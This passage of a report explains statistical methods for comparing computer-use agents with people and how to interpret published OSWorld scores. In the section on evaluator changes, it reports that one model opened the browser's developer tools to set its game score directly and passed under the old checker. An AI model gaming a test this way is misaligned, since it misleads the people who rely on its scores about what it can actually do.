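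*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used such a model to compare people with an AI system on 122 test items. Relative to people alone, the odds ratio for AI alone was 1.03, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.45. Three ways of combining the two had odds ratios of about 2.7 to 2.8, enough to raise a success rate of 50% to about 73%. People and the AI therefore each contributed something, even though they had about the same average success rate. But when the researchers combined several people's answers by majority vote, none of the conditions differed significantly from people working alone.

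The statistical model needs a term for the task. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. With a term for the subject only, the standard error of the gap between two models was 1.57 points. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30. Including a term for the application but not for the task would be the equivalent mistake in a computer-use comparison.

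### Tests for step accuracy

An agent and a person usually take different numbers of steps, so their steps can't be paired one to one. The tester should resample whole tasks, keeping all the steps from both sides, and recalculate the gap in step accuracy each time. Resampling single steps would make the confidence interval too narrow, as it does for a single agent's score.

### "No significant difference" is not "as good as people"

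The unpaired test on 277 and 267 tasks found no significant difference, but this doesn't show that the agent is as good as the students. A small test can miss a large gap. If an agent finishes 22 of 40 tasks and people finish 28, the p-value is 0.16, but the 95% interval for the difference in success rate runs from the agent being 36 points behind to 6 points ahead. Anyone who reads "not significant" as "equal" could claim that an agent matches people just by testing it on very few tasks.

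Doria, De Rosa and colleagues write in *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) that "a difference test cannot show that two groups are the same." They use a non-inferiority test, which checks that the agent is not worse than people by more than a stated margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a simple procedure. Before the test, researchers choose the largest shortfall that wouldn't matter. Afterwards, they check that the 95% interval for the gap excludes any larger shortfall.

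The table applies this to the same invented agent.

| Comparison | 95% interval for the gap | Less than 5 points worse? | Less than 3 points worse? | Significantly better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | −3.6 to +9.1 | Yes | Not shown | No |
| Paired, low overlap | −3.2 to +8.6 | Yes | Not shown | No |
| Paired, high overlap | +0.1 to +5.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With a margin of 5 points, the agent is non-inferior in all three cases. Equivalence is a stronger claim because it requires the whole interval to lie between −5 and +5. None of the three cases meets that condition, since the agent could be more than 5 points better.

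An agent can also be non-inferior and still worse than people. If the interval ran from −4 to −1, the agent would be significantly worse, but by less than 5 points. A report should therefore state the interval as well as the test result.

The margin needs a justification. Five points on OSWorld is about 18 tasks, which may be too many for an office that has to repair each failure by hand. A tester who picks a margin of 5 after seeing an interval that starts at −3.6 learns nothing from the test. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, sets a 2-point margin for accuracy in advance. When an interval includes zero and supports no claim of superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, the audit reports only that it detected no difference.

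Whether the agent passes also depends on the error rate the test allows. Checking a 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority when the agent is worse by exactly the margin. Doria and colleagues allow 5% before correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% allowance, the lower limit of the unpaired gap rises from −3.6 to −2.6 points, so the agent passes even with a 3-point margin.

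Their own study compared nine models with a group of top human analysts on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Each model made five attempts at each of two programs, and each attempt earned up to seven points for understanding. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 were non-inferior to the analysts on both programs, with a margin of one point. That margin is about 14 points on a percentage scale, much looser than the 5 points used above. Two programs are also too few to show much about reverse engineering in general.

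### How many tasks a test needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Testers usually aim for 80%. For an unpaired test, the number of tasks that each side needs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[S_A(1-S_A) + S_H(1-S_H)\right]}{\delta^2}$$

Here *δ* is the difference to detect, 1.96 sets the significance level at 0.05, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Detecting a difference of 5 points between success rates near 75% takes about 1,200 tasks per group, more than three times OSWorld's 369. With 369 tasks, an unpaired test can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. With OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is about 19 points if the scores are near 50%.

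A paired test needs fewer tasks if the two sides tend to finish the same ones.

| Share of tasks on which the results differ | Tasks needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|
| 34%, as in the low-overlap case | about 1,050 |
| 18% | about 560 |
| 6.5%, as in the high-overlap case | about 200 |

Pairing only slightly reduces the number of tasks needed in the low-overlap case, which is probably the more realistic one. Showing non-inferiority doesn't take fewer tasks. If an agent is exactly as good as people, an unpaired test with a 5-point margin also needs about 1,200 tasks per group for 80% power.

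Repeating runs makes smaller differences detectable, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one run to ten for both models lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repeating tasks is harder with people, so testers would have to recruit more people instead.

### Testing many agents and measures

Comparing five agents with people on three measures takes 15 tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or 54%.

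The chance of at least one false positive is usually lower than it would be if the tests were independent, because they share tasks and people. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared all six pairs. At least one pair differed "significantly" in 19% of the simulations, compared with 26% for independent tests and the intended 5%.

Testers can correct for this by adjusting the p-values:

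- **Bonferroni** multiplies every p-value by the number of tests.
- **Holm** multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false results among those that the tester calls significant, not the chance of making any mistake.

In an invented example, a tester compares one agent with people on three measures.

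| Measure | Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Progress score | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| Step accuracy | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.040 |

All three differences are significant before correction and after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but only the difference in success rate remains significant under the other two corrections. A tester can avoid much of this problem by choosing one main measure in advance.

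If the tester had tried five agents and reported only the best, the high-overlap result would no longer be statistically significant, because a Bonferroni correction would raise its p-value from 0.04 to 0.21.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change which differences between models are significant. Mandujano Reyes compared six small language models, and five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction but three did after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. *evalci* includes a similar check of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking weren't significant. Those gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 points, and a computer-use benchmark with a few hundred tasks is far less likely to detect gaps that small.

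### People and agents in terminal programs

*Beyond Task Completion* (October 2026) has data that most comparisons lack, from several people and several agents attempting the same tasks. Hu, Wang and colleagues tested terminal user interfaces, which are programs, such as file managers and database tools, that draw menus and panels with text characters and rely mainly on the keyboard.

The study covers 84 tasks in 15 programs created in 2026. Six people with more than five years of programming experience each attempted every task in shuffled order, without a mouse. The main analysis uses their first attempts. The agents worked in the same programs through the keyboard, and the same automatic checks scored people and agents. Hu and colleagues tested five configurations of DeepSeek models, which received the screen as plain text, text with colour labels, or an image. Each configuration attempted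 every task three times.

The table shows results for DeepSeek V4 Pro with plain text. The rank correlation measures how closely the order of the tasks for people matches their order for the agent. It is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if there is no relationship.

| Measure | People | Agent | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 76.4% | 82.9% | 0.35 | −0.03 to 0.57 |
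| Effort to understand the task | 57 seconds | 18,290 reasoning tokens | 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.75 |
| Key presses | 43.5 | 34.1 | 0.77 | 0.46 to 0.88 |

People and the agent had fairly similar average success rates but often succeeded on different tasks. On five tasks, the agent had a high completion rate and people had a low one, and on six tasks the reverse was true. These differences partly cancel out in the average.

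The agent's 6.5-point lead is also uncertain, because the six people's scores ranged from 61.9% to 86.9% and three of them beat the agent. If the six are a sample of experienced terminal users, the 95% interval for the average user's score is roughly 64% to 89%, which includes the agent's score. An unpaired test that treated all the attempts as independent would find the lead significant, with an interval from about +0.6 to +12.5 points, but it would ignore the differences between people.

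The correlation of 0.35 for task completion is weak evidence for or against a link between people's and agents' strengths, because its interval includes both zero and values as high as 0.57. Completion rates are also coarse and noisy, since three runs allow only four possible scores per task, and this tends to lower a correlation.

Tasks that took people longer also tended to need more reasoning from the agent, and the two ranked tasks even more similarly by number of key presses. The similarity in key presses is partly because some tasks require more typing, but the correlation was still 0.48 for keys that don't enter text, such as arrows and Enter. People and the agent worked differently, though, with navigation keys making up 42.4% of people's key presses and 14.2% of the agent's.

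The pattern held in all five configurations. None correlated significantly with people on task completion, while all ten correlations for effort were significant. The four configurations that read the screen as text completed 82.9% to 84.1% of tasks, and the image configuration, which used a different model, completed 68.3%.

A high correlation doesn't mean that the agent and the person spend similar amounts of effort. If an agent took ten times as long as a person on every task, the rank correlation would still be 1. Hu and colleagues compare only how tasks rank by the effort of understanding them, because that effort is measured in seconds for people and reasoning tokens for the agent. Key presses can be compared directly, and the agent used about a fifth fewer.

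The study covers six experienced users and keyboard-only work, so the results may not apply to ordinary office software. People could also learn a program from one task to the next, but the agent couldn't.

### Reporting paired differences

*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of how to report paired results, though it compares the same agents under different conditions, not agents with people. Its 200 web tasks depend on what the user is looking at, as seen by a wearable camera. An agent gets complete written instructions, the whole video in advance, or the video bit by bit as it works.

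The table shows the differences in success rate, in percentage points, for four of the six main models. The 95% intervals come from resampling the original video recordings.

| Model | Whole video minus written instructions | Video during the task minus whole video |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | −10.0 (−16.0 to −4.0) | +3.0 (−1.0 to +7.0) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −13.0 (−19.0 to −7.0) | −0.5 (−7.0 to +5.5) |
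| Kimi K2.6 | −37.0 (−45.0 to −28.5) | −1.5 (−8.5 to +5.0) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | −33.0 (−41.5 to −24.0) | −0.5 (−7.5 to +6.5) |

Every model did significantly worse with the whole video than with written instructions. No model differed significantly between the two video conditions, but that doesn't show the conditions are equivalent. With a 5-point margin, only Terra's result would show that receiving the video during the task is no worse.

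Chen and colleagues also report that Qwen finished 83 tasks when it had the whole video and 82 when the video arrived during the task. It finished 27 tasks only in the first condition and 26 only in the second. Each task had only one run per condition, so not all of those 53 differences come from the condition; some come from variation between runs. When the researchers ran 92 other task versions three times each, DeepSeek succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 24 of them.

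## Reading published scores

The tests in the previous section need results for every task, but most developers publish only a headline percentage. Seven questions help a reader work out what that number means:

1. Is it full completion, progress or step accuracy?
2. Which tasks did the agent attempt, and from which release of the benchmark?
3. What evaluator scored the runs?
4. How many runs did the testers make, and did they report the average or the best?
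5. What effort setting and step budget did the agent have?
6. What tools could it use?
7. What human score is there to compare it with?

The OSWorld 2.0 scores published since July 2026 are a good test of these questions, because the answers are the same for few of the scores. Most come from the companies that make the agents. As of early September, XLANG Lab hadn't updated the official leaderboard since 25 June.

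### A progress score in the headlines

In August 2026, Simular, which makes computer-use agents, announced that its agent Sai had a "73% success rate" on OSWorld 2.0 (*Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs*, 2026). The 73.0% is a progress score. Further down the announcement, Simular reports that Sai finished 28.25% of the tasks.

A day later, Cross (2026) repeated the wrong label in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, calling the figure a "completion rate" and writing that agents could handle roughly three-quarters of operational tasks without human help. The article also discussed the cost of the "27% failure rate". Someone who gave Sai 100 workflows like those in the benchmark should expect about 72 failures, so a budget for 27 would cover just over a third of them.

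Like Simular, Anthropic used a confusing label. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 labels a score of 70.57% "first-attempt success rate". In Anthropic's September retest, the model finished 39.6% of the tasks, so the 70.57% is almost certainly a progress score too. The highest full-completion rate on any of the leaderboards by early December was 44.33%, so an unlabelled OSWorld 2.0 score above 50% is very likely to be a progress score.

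The table shows agents for which both measures exist. The Fable 5.1 figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and Snorkel AI's figures come from its *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard. Meta's own figures come from Steel.dev. The last column uses the same formula as the table of June results.

| Agent | Tested by | Progress score | Tasks finished | Progress on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
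| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% | 62% |
| Sai, October | Simular | 77.3% | 41.7% | 61% |
| Sai, August | Simular | 73.0% | 28.25% | 62% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Snorkel AI | 69.56% | 39.25% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.31% | 31.43% | 54% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.72% | 27.34% | 49% |

In June, the strongest models got about 36% to 43% of the way through the tasks they didn't finish. The newer agents get 49% to 62% of the way, so part of the rise in progress scores comes from agents getting further in tasks they still don't finish.

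Agents still rank differently on progress and completion. Sai's August progress score is 4.7 points above Snorkel's score for Opus 5, but Sai finished about three fewer tasks. That difference could be due to chance, but the two results don't support the claim that Sai finishes more work than Opus 5. Simular compared Sai's full completion rate with those of GPT-5.6 Sol (23.14%) and the older Claude Opus 4.7 (13.10%), but not Opus 5.

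Leaderboards also differ in which of the two measures they use. Unlike Epoch AI, Steel.dev ranks agents by progress, because progress separates them better. Steel.dev's summary gives 32.0% as the best full-completion rate it tracks, but the note on the leaderboard's first row gives 41.7%.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out on 9 November, but neither Steel.dev's list in late November nor Snorkel's in early December had an OSWorld 2.0 score for the newest models, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Snorkel lists pass rates of 46.9% for Fable 5.2 and 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark of long professional tasks.

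### One model, five scores

XLANG Lab released the OSWorld 2.0 tasks in June and a corrected version on 8 August. In October, Simular reported results on a later release, OSWorld 2.1. Claude Opus 5 has at least five progress scores across these versions.

| Tested by | Tasks | Progress score | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | Release not stated | 70.57% | Not given |
| Anthropic, September | August release with further fixes | 75.4% | 39.6% |
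| XLANG Lab, quoted by OpenAI | August release, offline tasks only | 70.2% | Not given |
| Snorkel AI, lower entry | Release not stated | 68.31% | 31.43% |
| Snorkel AI, higher entry | Release not stated | 77.67% | 44.33% |

Both Snorkel entries use the maximum effort setting, yet they differ by 9 points on progress and 13 on full completion. Simular quotes 77.67% as Opus 5's score on OSWorld 2.1, so the higher entry probably comes from that version of the benchmark.

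The 44.33% score may also leave out some tasks. Among totals up to 108 tasks, only 97 can give that percentage, with 43 successes. If Snorkel ran the test once, 11 of the 108 tasks have no result, and counting them as failures would lower the rate to 39.8%.

Anthropic's own score for Opus 5 rose by almost five points between July and September. For the September score, Anthropic used the August release with XLANG Lab's later fixes and its own fixes to the task set-up and grading scripts. It says the new results aren't directly comparable with those on earlier releases. The effort setting may also have changed, since Anthropic states it only for September.

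Lists that mix releases can exaggerate an improvement. In September, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 77.9% and its predecessor, Fable 5, at 66.1%, an apparent gain of 11.8 points. Fable 5 scored 72.9% when Anthropic retested it under the same conditions as Fable 5.1, so the real gain was about 5 points.

The same list had GPT-6 Astra at 72.6%, 5.3 points behind Fable 5.1. OpenAI tested Astra only on the August tasks that work without internet access, so that comparison isn't fair either. Opus 5 was scored under both sets of conditions, so it can be used to compare the two models. Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 by 2.5 points in Anthropic's tests, and Astra beat Opus 5 by 2.4 points in OpenAI's comparison, which puts Fable 5.1 and Astra about level. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ and each score varies by chance.

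### Changes to the evaluator

A new benchmark release can change how tasks are scored as well as the tasks themselves. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to reach a target score in the dinosaur game built into Chrome. According to Simular, Claude Opus 4.7 opened the browser's developer tools, set its score to 150 and sent it to the server. The older evaluator passed that run, but the current one gives zero to any run that uses the developer tools.

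Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the checkpoints that need a model, while XLANG Lab's official judge in June was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The choice of judge has little effect on the progress score because model-judged checkpoints supply 11.53% of the credit. Even if two judges disagreed on 5% of that credit, the score would change by at most 0.6 points. Full completion is more sensitive to a single rejected checkpoint.

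Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. These filters stop the model when a request looks dangerous, and any OSWorld 2.0 task in which they intervened scored zero. Anthropic says this probably lowered the result, so the 41.7% is a fair guide to what customers get but may understate what the model can do.

### Averages, best runs and best settings

Anthropic's OSWorld 2.0 figures are averages of five runs. Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three runs, according to Steel.dev. The best of three runs is typically about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, so if Argon's scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, its average would be around 67.5%.

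OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort setting, which similarly inflates the result. If five settings were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. The inflation is smaller if one setting is actually better, because that setting would usually score highest anyway.

Simular gives Sai a progress score of 77.3% on OSWorld 2.1, or 79.4% "counting repeated runs". It doesn't explain how it counted the repeated runs, so 77.3% is the safer figure to quote.

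Effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts, make a large difference to scores. Snorkel's leaderboard has two entries for Opus 5 at each of five settings. Using the entry with the lower progress score at each setting, progress rises from 54.89% at the lowest effort to 68.31% at the highest, and the share of tasks finished rises from 22.32% to 31.43%. Comparing one developer's model at low effort with another's at maximum is therefore misleading.

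The gap between two models can also depend on the step budget. On Yutori's list, GPT-5.5 had a progress score of 46.7% with 150 steps, compared with 20.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. With 500 steps, they scored 49.5% and 49.1%. Much of the gap at 150 steps probably arose because GPT-5.5 could send several commands per step and Opus 4.7 only one.

### The program around the model

A published score measures a model together with the program that runs it. *StateAct*, from July 2026, describes a set-up in which the main agent uses code to work on files and program data. It hands the screen to a helper agent only when necessary, which happened in 28 of the 108 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 26.9% of the tasks this way, compared with 20.6% in XLANG Lab's test, and its progress score rose from 54.8% to 61.6%. Each task cost about a ninth as much as it did when working from screenshots alone. A version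 without the helper scored 45.9% on progress, so the minority of tasks that needed the screen had a large effect on the score.

Sai also combines several models and writes code to carry out long stretches of work. Simular puts Sai's cost at $15.70 per task in August, compared with $23.70 for Opus 5 and $26.62 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is useful to a buyer choosing a product, but less useful for judging which underlying model is best at using a computer, because Sai's program does part of the work.

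### OSWorld-Verified and the human score

OSWorld 2.0 has no published human success rate, so Fable 5.1's scores of 77.9% and 41.7% can't be used to measure the gap with people. OSWorld-Verified does have an approximate human reference, the students' 72.36% from 2024. The table shows leading scores from Yutori's copy of the official results, updated on 7 August, and from Steel.dev's list of developers' self-reported scores.

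| System | Score | What the entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Indeed Agent | 90.2% | One run, with coding actions |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% | Alibaba's own figure |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | One run |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.4% | Anthropic's own figure, average of five runs on 361 tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | One run |

These differences are hard to interpret. Anthropic first reported 79.6% for Mythos Preview, and the score rose by 5.8 points after the company revised the program that runs the test. That increase is larger than the gap between the first and third systems in the table.

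Leading agents pass more of the benchmark's checks than computer science students who were new to the software, by a margin much larger than chance would explain. On 369 tasks, a score of 86.0% has a 95% interval of about 82% to 89%, while the students' interval is 68% to 77%.

The size of the lead is less certain because the students took the tests before the repairs. The lead also doesn't show that agents are better than people who use these programs every day, or that they are faster.

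Claims that an agent has overtaken people should also give the number of attempts. Simular says that its Agent S was the first to reach human-level performance on OSWorld, with 72.6% in December 2025. The official leaderboard lists that entry as using two models and ten attempts at each task. With Claude Opus 4.5 and a single attempt at each task, the agent averaged 66.0% over five runs. That is about six points below the students, who probably had one attempt each.

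A high score on OSWorld-Verified also doesn't imply a high score on longer tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% there but finished only 36.1% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks in Anthropic's September test. Opus 5 scored lower on OSWorld-Verified (83.4%) but higher on OSWorld 2.0 (39.6%). Safeguards may explain part of that reversal, because Fable 5 scored zero on OSWorld 2.0 tasks where they intervened.
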